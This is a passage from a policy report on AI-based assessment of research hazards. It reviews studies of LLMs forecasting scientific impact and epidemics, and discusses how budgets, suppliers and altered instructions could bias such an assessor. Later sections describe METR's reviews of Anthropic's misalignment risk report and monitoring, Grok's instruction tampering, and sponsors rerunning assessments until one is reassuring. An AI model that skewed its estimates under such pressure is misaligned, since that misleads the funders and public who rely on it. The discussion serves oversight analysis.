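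GPT-5-mini's ten-year estimate did best overall. Papers it scored highly were 10.6 times as likely to be among the most cited by patents as papers picked at random. It found 55.9% of these most-cited papers. The score based on the five features found 89.0%, but only by rating far more papers highly, so a person would have more false alarms to sort through.

The estimates were much less precise for single papers. The correlation between the ten-year estimate and actual patent citations was 0.49 in pharmacology and 0.06 in business and management (1 would be perfect agreement). When the researchers averaged the scores by field, the correlation across fields rose to about 0.9. The model therefore predicted which fields would be useful to inventors well, but predicted the usefulness of single papers only moderately well.

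Comparison with random selection is a weak test, because an experienced patent examiner or biologist would also beat it. The study did not include such an expert for comparison. The sample may also make the screening look better or worse than it would be in practice, because the researchers deliberately favored papers that patents had cited. Patents had cited about 85% of the papers first selected, compared with about 20% of the biotechnology papers in the database. The researchers corrected for this in the correlations but do not describe a correction for the screening results.

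The more serious doubt is that the models may have learned from their training data which papers became famous, since even the newest papers were a decade old when the models scored them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that only tests on new papers could show that the method forecasts anything. They also suspect that technical vocabulary and talk of applications can inflate a score. Applicants could easily exploit this once they knew a funder used such a system.

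### Surprising papers

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, avoided the problem of memory by studying more than two million papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. They did not ask the models for an opinion. They measured how improbable each model found the words of a paper's abstract, a quantity called perplexity:

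perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or parts of words in the abstract and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each one after reading those before it. A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among nine equally likely words. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result only slightly, which suggests that it reflects a paper's ideas as well as its style.

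The averages below come from one of the five models, Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters.

| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Papers that a panel of scientists called surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers cited in Nature's 2024 list of ten people who shaped science | 12.25 |
| Chemical & Engineering News' "fascinating findings" of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
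| Physics World's ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Other original research articles | 9.15 |
| Papers that the panel called unsurprising | 9.14 |

Retracted articles scored almost the same as those connected with Nature's list. High perplexity therefore indicates that a paper is unusual, but does not distinguish brilliant papers from wrong ones. Zhang and Evans likewise found that surprising papers in the natural and social sciences were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Reviewers also disagreed more about these papers and expressed more uncertainty, although some of these differences did not appear with every model.

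The title claims more than the data can support, because papers published since 2023 are too recent to have proved transformative. The study measured early signs, such as awards, press lists, peer review and the standing of journals. The most surprising papers received fewer citations in the short term. Zhang and Evans expect these papers to become more influential later, but this has not yet been confirmed.

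Filtering papers by perplexity would take little compute, but it would be crude. The most surprising 1% of the research articles in the table would still be about 16,000 papers, and most would be neither breakthroughs nor mistakes. Zhang and Evans point out that the method can also miss a new technique described in ordinary language. A virologist who makes a pathogen more dangerous by a standard method could easily write an unsurprising abstract.

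### Influence is a poor guide to danger

Both studies concern influence, and a system that predicts influence well could still be useless for predicting harm. Patent citations show that inventors found a paper relevant, but people who misuse a result do not apply for patents. A method that interests only a few specialists could also be the most dangerous in its field. Researchers can also decide not to do the work, as they did with mirror bacteria, which leaves no paper to score.

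The two subjects overlap a little. A method that is easy to carry out and reuse helps inventors, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse it. Some of the five features that Tao and colleagues scored might therefore help to estimate q, the chance in the earlier calculation that somebody turns a known result into a disaster. To find out, researchers would need to score a set of papers that specialists had already rated for danger and check whether the scores agreed with the ratings. This first test would measure agreement with specialists rather than accuracy.

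### AI and skilled human forecasters

Forecasts of events are easier to check because the events either happen or don't. Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

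In 2024 several researchers announced that AI had nearly matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain the flaws in these claims. Some tests used too few questions. Others included events that had happened before the model's training ended, so the model could remember them, or let the model find later news reports while searching the web.

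ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding questions about the future, avoids much of this. In summer 2024, ForecastBench compared models with two groups of people on 200 questions. Each person answered 20 of them, and each group's answers were combined.

| Forecaster, summer 2024 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, combined | 0.096 |
| Members of the public, combined | 0.121 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |
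| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.133 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 |

The best model was therefore about as accurate as a crowd of ordinary people, and probably more accurate than most individuals in it. These results are more than two years old, and much stronger models have since replaced those in the table. Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer reasoning models were consistently beating older ones in forecasting contests, so the table shows a minimum for AI's forecasting ability, not the current gap.

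A panel of superforecasters is also a demanding standard for an assessment office. Nobody knows how the US Office's staff would have done on such questions, but they probably would not have beaten people chosen for their skill at answering them. So current models may well be better than the average assessor on short-term yes-or-no questions. An office could easily check this by having staff and models answer the same questions with set resolution dates.

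### Growth that suddenly stops

Good scores on yes-or-no questions can hide serious mistakes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested up to 31 models on forecasts of quantities, such as the number of measles cases several weeks ahead. The models gave each forecast as a range of five points, from a low estimate to a high one, and the researchers scored the whole range against the outcome. They then checked whether more capable models, as measured by an index of general benchmarks, had done better.

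The opposite was true on some series. In the table, a correlation of +1 means that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 means that it always forecast worse.

| What the models forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that grow quickly, then decline | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with a similar break | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
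| House prices in 19 American cities, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, two weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The two simulations suggest that the cause is accelerating growth before a sudden break. More capable models kept their usual advantage if growth had been steady before the break. When growth had been accelerating, they detected the acceleration and extrapolated it, so their high estimates rose enormously while their low estimates hardly moved. The high estimates were then far too high once growth stopped. Modern influenza data, where outbreaks grow less explosively, showed no clear effect in either direction.

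This did not show up on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a country has 100 cases today and will have 500 next month, and one model's high estimate is 1,000 while another's is a million. Both models correctly predict that cases will exceed 100, so both score well on that question, but a hospital that relied on the second would prepare for far too many patients. In a simulated world based on a strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on the matching questions about amounts.

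Telling the models what a series measured helped only sometimes. When the researchers said that a series showed Covid-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models became the better forecasters. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

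This finding matters for research hazards because an epidemic caused by an escaped pathogen would probably grow at an accelerating rate until people changed their behaviour or became immune, which is the pattern that caused the errors. A mistake in L, the size of the disaster, distorts the estimate of expected harm as much as a mistake in the probabilities does, and a seven-millionfold error in L would make the rest of the calculation irrelevant.

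The results do not show that AI forecasts of epidemics are generally bad, or how often such failures would occur, because Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data for the fact that growth had ended in each. Only the measles data covered both ordinary and severe seasons. In the main tests with real data, the models saw unlabelled numbers and used as little reasoning as their settings allowed, whereas an assessor would know what it was forecasting and could reason for longer. More reasoning may not fix the problem, though, since the effect in the strategy game was stronger among models that reasoned at length. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model tested, and the results do not establish whether its successors have the same fault.

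An assessor could also get round the problem by having AI build an epidemiological model, with explicit assumptions about immunity and behaviour, and run it many times. The study did not test this approach, but it would let people inspect the assumptions, which they cannot do when an AI simply produces a range.

The direction of the error also matters. Estimates that were too high in most measles seasons were closer to the truth in the severe ones. For a funder worried about catastrophe, overestimating the hazard in a single case may be less dangerous than underestimating it. But an assessor that predicted a disaster from every experiment would lose its credibility before it reached the one that deserved the warning.

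### What AI can do now

An office could already hand much of its routine work to AI. Whether it should use AI for the rest depends on how much harm an error would do and how easily someone would notice it.

| Part of an assessment | AI's present ability |
|---|---|
| Translations, summaries and meeting notes | About as good as staff for most purposes, with a check |
| Searching large collections of text for topics | Much faster than staff, but with false results and gaps |
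| Criticising drafts | A useful extra reader, too agreeable to replace outside reviewers |
| Picking out published papers that inventors will use | Better than chance; not compared with specialists |
| Yes-or-no forecasts of ordinary events | Equal to a crowd in 2024 and better since; possibly ahead of most assessors |
| Estimating the size of a fast-growing harm | Unreliable when the model works directly from the numbers |
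| Setting out policy options for a dangerous project | Untested, though the chatbots in Bern strayed into recommendations |
| The probability of a rare catastrophe | Untested |

The evidence in the first row comes from staff experience, not a blind comparison, but translation errors are usually easy to find and correct. A false negative in the second row is harder to find and correct, because if a search misses the one paper that describes a dangerous method, the results will not show that it is missing. An office can reduce this risk by adding papers it already knows are relevant to the material being searched and counting how many the search finds.

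The last row is the most important for research hazards, but it cannot be filled in from ordinary forecasting scores. Suppose a type of experiment has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. One assessor gives the correct probability and another says one in a hundred thousand. On average, their Brier scores will differ by only about one millionth. The gap between the superforecasters and the best model in 2024 was 0.026, more than 25,000 times as large. A model could therefore rank first in every comparison of forecasters while underestimating the chance of disaster a hundredfold.

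Other scoring rules penalize such mistakes more heavily, but they still require observed outcomes. If the risk is one in a thousand, an evaluator would have to follow about a thousand comparable projects to expect one catastrophe. Lee and colleagues list the scarcity of similar events among the main obstacles to training models to forecast, and this obstacle is greatest for rare catastrophes. Human experts face it too, so the lack of a test is not a reason to trust their probabilities more than a model's.

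Evaluators can test parts of the estimate against outcomes, such as the infections that laboratories report among their staff and whether other groups reproduce a published method within five years. They can also check whether an assessor's probabilities are consistent with each other without waiting for any outcome. For example, the chance of a release within ten years cannot be smaller than the chance within five, and the language models that Lee and colleagues reviewed often broke simple rules of this kind. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and records of laboratory infections cannot show how likely somebody is to deliberately turn a published result into a weapon.

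## How political and budget pressure would act on an AI-based assessor

Nobody can check estimates of rare catastrophes against outcomes, so a sponsor or supplier could push an AI-based assessor's estimates up or down without causing a visible mistake. The older offices came under pressure through their budgets, appointments, questions, information and publications, and some suffered for other people's work. An AI-based assessor would face the same pressures, often in a changed form. It would also face pressure from the company that supplies the model and from whoever writes the model's instructions or chooses its training data.

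No AI-based assessor of research hazards has faced a fight over its budget. The closest existing examples are organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities: Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and METR, a non-profit research group. Like an assessor of research hazards, they judge work at an early stage and need information from the people whose work they judge.

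### The yearly budget

Congress ended the US Office of Technology Assessment by leaving it out of one spending bill, and a legislature could close an AI-based assessor the same way. A partial budget cut would be harder to notice than a closure.

The US Office completed about 750 products in 22 years, or about 34 a year. At its 1995 budget, that is roughly $0.6 million per product. As an illustration, an AI-based assessor might make 1,000 assessments a year at $200 of computing each and employ 15 people at $250,000 a year each. Computing would then be about 5% of its budget. The table shows what happens if the sponsor cuts that budget by about half, assuming each person works 1,700 hours a year.

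| Illustration | Full budget | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Salaries | $3.75 million (15 people) | $1.75 million (7 people) |
| Total | $3.95 million | $1.95 million |
| Assessments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff time per assessment | about 26 hours | about 12 hours |

Switching off the AI would save only $200,000, so nearly all of the cut has to fall on the staff who check the output, call specialists and talk to the programme managers who decide on grants. The software would still produce 1,000 reports, and the sponsor could cite that number as proof that the cut did no harm. A cut of this size at the US Office would have meant fewer reports, which committees might have noticed.

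The result depends on the invented price of computing. Teams of AI agents that work for days would cost much more, and at $3,750 per assessment the computing would cost as much as the staff. A director could then cut either the depth of the AI's work or the number of reviewers.

One safeguard is to require a minimum number of hours of human review before any assessment is released, so that a budget cut visibly reduces output. But reviewers under pressure can sign off reports they have hardly read, and a growing backlog would leave some dangerous projects unexamined.

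Britain has funded its AI Security Institute generously. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's multi-year settlement of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024.

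### Appointments

Senators placed their own aides on the US Office's staff in the 1970s, and in 2026 the president nominated a White House budget official to run GAO. In an office of analysts, a partisan director has to persuade or replace many people, some of whom will resign or talk to journalists. An AI-based assessor might need only one or two people to choose the model and maintain its instructions. Whoever appoints them could change every report without having to ask an analyst to write something untrue.

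Each change to the assessor's instructions could require approval from two people appointed by different bodies, perhaps the funder and a scientific academy. This protects the assessor only while the two bodies want different things. If both want a popular field of research to go ahead, neither has a reason to object to milder wording.

### The choice of question

According to one senator, supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider avoided an assessment by not asking for one. An AI assessor could largely avoid this problem, because it could read every proposal in a funder's queue without anyone requesting a study. But staff could still read only the few proposals it flags, so the pressure would shift to the threshold for flagging. If staff read the riskiest 5% of 1,000 proposals and a new director lowers that to 2%, they will read 20 proposals instead of 50, and the other 30 will go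 without staff review even though nobody refused to study them.

A sponsor can also change what an assessor looks for without closing it or holding a vote, as the British and US governments did in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre's duties included assessing foreign AI systems, and that September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both institutes continued to study serious security risks, and a small institute may do better work with a narrower remit.

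For research hazards, a funder could promise to submit every proposal of a defined type, such as any that involves changing how a pathogen spreads. Someone would have to define that type, and GAO's review of pathogen research found that a vague phrase can make a large difference. Staff could also read a random sample of the proposals that the system did not flag. That would discourage gross abuse but would often miss individual cases. If 950 unflagged proposals include ten dangerous ones, a random sample of 20 has about a one-in-five chance of containing at least one of them.

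### Access to information

The CIA refused the US Office access for its work on missile defence. An AI-based assessor would depend less on such permission for anything scientists have published, since it could read far more than the Office's staff could. But grant proposals, laboratory notes and safety records are mostly private, and laboratories would have a new reason to withhold them if the assessor had to send them to a commercial supplier's computers.

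The British institute's experience shows how fragile voluntary access can be. It has tested many leading models before their release, but it has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

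The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. None of these accounts reports a complaint about the quality of the institute's tests. The institute's money, staff and good relations with companies did not help when a foreign government intervened.

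A legal right to information is the obvious safeguard. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee also acknowledged that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, so even a strong British law might not have secured access to the models that September.

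A research funder is better placed, because it can make disclosure a condition of a grant. The condition would not reach private or foreign laboratories, and an applicant can disclose thousands of documents and still withhold one that raises concerns. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute build more on work that needs no privileged access. Their example is Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models, which several other national institutes use. An assessor of research hazards could likewise offer funders its methods even where it could not see the proposals.

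### Publication

The Pentagon kept the last three chapters of the US Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report from the public. METR's work for AI companies in 2026 involved the same kind of bargaining, with terms that varied by project.

| METR's project | What METR saw | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information | Redact private information, or withdraw without public notice |
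| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive private data | Redact any private information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October project concerned the risk that a company's own models might act against its wishes and cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called Anthropic's report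 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public version. The public cannot see those examples, so it has to decide whether to trust METR's description of them.

The November project went deeper but shared less with readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing but not whether it would change their minds.

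Anthropic had announced better terms in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised a METR team roughly the access that employees have, gave up any veto over what the team published, and limited redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The right to redact that METR described in November was broader, so either the new terms did not govern that project or Anthropic had not yet put them into practice.

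In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that society cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. This is right for most evidence about AI companies, but an assessor of research hazards could not publish all its evidence, because some of it would explain how to cause harm. It could let a few outsiders from rival institutions, with clearance, read the full text and publish their verdicts. Readers would then have to trust several groups instead of one, which is better, though whoever grants clearance could exclude critics.

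AI also gives sponsors a way to suppress a finding that was impractical at older offices, where human analysts wrote the reports. They can rerun an assessment many times and publish the version they prefer. Suppose a model correctly rates a project as dangerous 90% of the time and calls it safe the other 10%, and that the runs are independent. A sponsor who runs the assessment 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one reassuring version. To prevent this, the assessor could fix the number of runs beforehand, publish the middle estimate and keep a record of every run for outsiders to audit. The sponsor could still experiment privately with the same model to find instructions that produce a milder answer, then ask the assessor to use them.

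### Retaliation for unrelated work

GAO's science team nearly lost staff in 2025 because other parts of GAO had found that the administration was withholding money illegally. An AI-based assessor would be small enough to operate independently with its own budget. This would keep it out of a larger agency's disputes but leave it without that agency's defenders. It could also be drawn into disputes involving its AI supplier.

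In 2026, American officials gained some influence over who could use the newest AI models. OpenAI restricted a new model's release in June at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun choosing which organisations got access. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. The stated reason for the controls was cybersecurity, and there is no sign that anyone used them to punish a critic. Still, the government could leave an assessor that had annoyed it off the list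 of approved users without a legislative vote.

The assessor could keep a downloaded copy of an open-weight model as a backup, since nobody could switch it off remotely. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A lag of a few months might be acceptable for reading papers. The harder problem is political, because many of these models come from Chinese developers, and an opponent could easily make that sound sinister.

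### The company that supplies the model

The US Office hired outside experts with known opinions, and critics could look up who had written what. An AI-based assessor would rely on models from one or two companies for nearly everything it wrote. Those companies sell their models to laboratories, do ambitious research of their own, and benefit when regulators leave that research alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), which makes the case for reviving the Office, argues that legislators shouldn't have to rely "solely on the sparknotes from a salesman" to understand a technology. An assessor that ran on these companies' models would only partly meet that objection.

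The conflict would be sharpest when the research in question is AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A slight preference in the assessor could decide a question that close. The *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed includes a section in which Anthropic's model Claude reviews the company's assessment. Claude's review may catch errors, but nobody outside Anthropic could count it as independent, however critical it was.

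Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but these may also block an assessor who asks how dangerous a virus experiment is. The assessor would need an exemption, which the supplier could grant, narrow or withdraw. The assessor might also have to criticise that supplier, for instance over The Next Web's report that the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over about eleven months.

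Running every assessment on models from rival companies is an affordable safeguard. In the illustration, using three models instead of one would raise the yearly cost from $3.95 million to $4.35 million, or about 10%, before counting the time staff spend on disagreements. If one supplier's model consistently underrates the hazards of that supplier's research, comparison with the other models should reveal it. The method is much less effective against a bias that the companies share, because their models are trained on much of the same text and all the companies gain if assessors regard AI research as safe. Staff should therefore take disagreement between models seriously but treat agreement as only weak evidence that an assessment is unbiased.

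### Instructions and training data

A change to an AI model's instructions or training data shifts all of its reports in the same direction, whereas human analysts in an office make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

Suppose each probability estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, in either direction. That is an error of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the average error over 1,000 reports is only about 1/√1000, or 0.03. If somebody then adds an instruction to avoid alarmism, and it halves every estimate, the estimates shift by 0.3 on the same scale. Nobody could detect that shift in a single report, where the ordinary error is three times as large, but it is about ten times the expected error in the average. Every project whose estimated risk had been up to twice the funder's limit would now pass.

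Such changes do happen. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which it then started publishing. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages, and readers of the published instructions found a recently added line that encouraged politically incorrect claims. Publishing the instructions helped outsiders find a likely cause, but only after the messages had appeared. Both biases were also easy to notice, whereas an instruction to be a little less alarmist about virus research would have attracted no attention on social media.

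Governments can apply the same pressure through purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order covering the language models that executive agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for its model's removal.

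Parts of the order would suit an assessor well. It directs suppliers to have their models acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, and lets them show neutrality by disclosing a model's instructions instead of its inner workings. But the buyer judges what counts as neutral. A federal AI plan published the same day called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. An official who regards climate change as ideological could object to an assessment of a geoengineering test that counts the harm of a warmer planet.

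The order does not apply to GAO, which belongs to Congress, but it would cover an assessor at a federal research funder such as NIH. It could also indirectly affect assessors it does not cover, because a company that sells to the government may prefer to adjust its model for all customers rather than maintain a separate government version. Those assessors would then receive a changed model even though nobody had tried to influence them.

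An assessor can publish its own instructions but not a supplier's training data. Reading the instructions also doesn't show how they affect the assessments, so the assessor needs tests. Staff could keep a private set of, say, 100 past proposals and rerun them whenever anyone changes the model or the instructions. If a change halved the probabilities across the set, comparing the results from before and after would show it quite easily. The comparison would not show which version was right, and a model might recognise the older proposals from its training.

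Staff may be tempted to leave these checks to another AI system. The Singapore Consensus warns that when AI developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight. If the instructions were published, applicants would learn which phrases raise concern and avoid them. Publishing the rules but keeping the test cases secret is probably the best compromise.

### Contracts, endowments and several sponsors

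A long contract, like the German office's five-year one, would protect an AI-based assessor from a single bad budget year. But AI changes so quickly that the operator would need to switch models many times in five years. The contract should leave the choice of model to the operator, because otherwise a sponsor who cannot cancel the contract could still insist on a particular supplier. An operator hoping for renewal would also have reason to soften its assessments in the contract's last year.

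With an endowment, the assessor would not need its funding renewed. At a spending rate of 4% a year, the assessor in the illustration would need a fund of about $99 million, which a large charity or a government with a one-off surplus could provide. It also would not have to find paying clients, as the Danish foundation does. But someone has to choose the trustees, and a donor who can give $100 million may have made the money in AI or biotechnology. Decision-makers would also have no built-in reason to pay attention to an endowed body, because they would not be funding it.

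Having several sponsors would make sudden closure less likely. Suppose each sponsor has a 5% chance of pulling out each year. An assessor with one sponsor has about a 60% chance of keeping its funding for ten years. An assessor with five equal sponsors who decide independently has a 99% chance of keeping at least one, but only a 68% chance of keeping three or more. The usual danger would then be gradual budget cuts, which would fall on the reviewers. Sponsors also tend to cut funding in the same recessions, so the true figures would be worse.

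The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, comes close to this arrangement. The writers had full discretion over the text, and no country could block a finding. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations, which makes it easier for so many governments to support. Its secretariat comes from just two organisations, the British institute and a Canadian research centre, so a decision in London could badly hurt the report despite the number of countries involved.

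Recording every run, publishing the instructions and comparing rival models would cost little and make interference easier to see, so these protections would be worth having first if money were short. They would not stop a sponsor who was willing to interfere openly. Only secure funding would do much to prevent that, and an endowment is the most secure of the three arrangements.

### Whether independence costs an assessor its audience

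People who advise governments often object that independence reduces influence. The British institute is part of the science ministry, which limits its independence but helps it get the government's attention. In November 2026 its directors could write directly to the prime minister, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Danish Board became freer when it became a foundation, but it lost its legal duty to report to parliament.

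METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its choices. It let companies leave the pilot silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the pilot gave it more direct access to private information and more control over what it wrote than earlier outside evaluations had.

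SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

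An assessor needs different amounts of independence from different groups, which the objection overlooks. It should be as independent as possible of the scientists whose project it assesses and of the company that supplies its model, since neither is its audience. But it has to stay close to the funder who makes the decision. The funder can safely tell the assessor which decisions are coming, when, and what would be useful to know, as long as the funder doesn't control the instructions, the choice of model or the number of runs. The German office has worked roughly this way for decades, although its committee also approves the outside experts.

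The rules could keep the funder's attention by requiring it to reply in writing to each serious warning before releasing any money. A funder could reply with boilerplate, but it would have to sign the reply, and that would matter if something later went wrong.

A little evidence also suggests that an assessor can criticise a company and keep its access. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But METR had accepted the conclusion on other evidence, and did so again in October and November. Nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator that publicly called the risk high.
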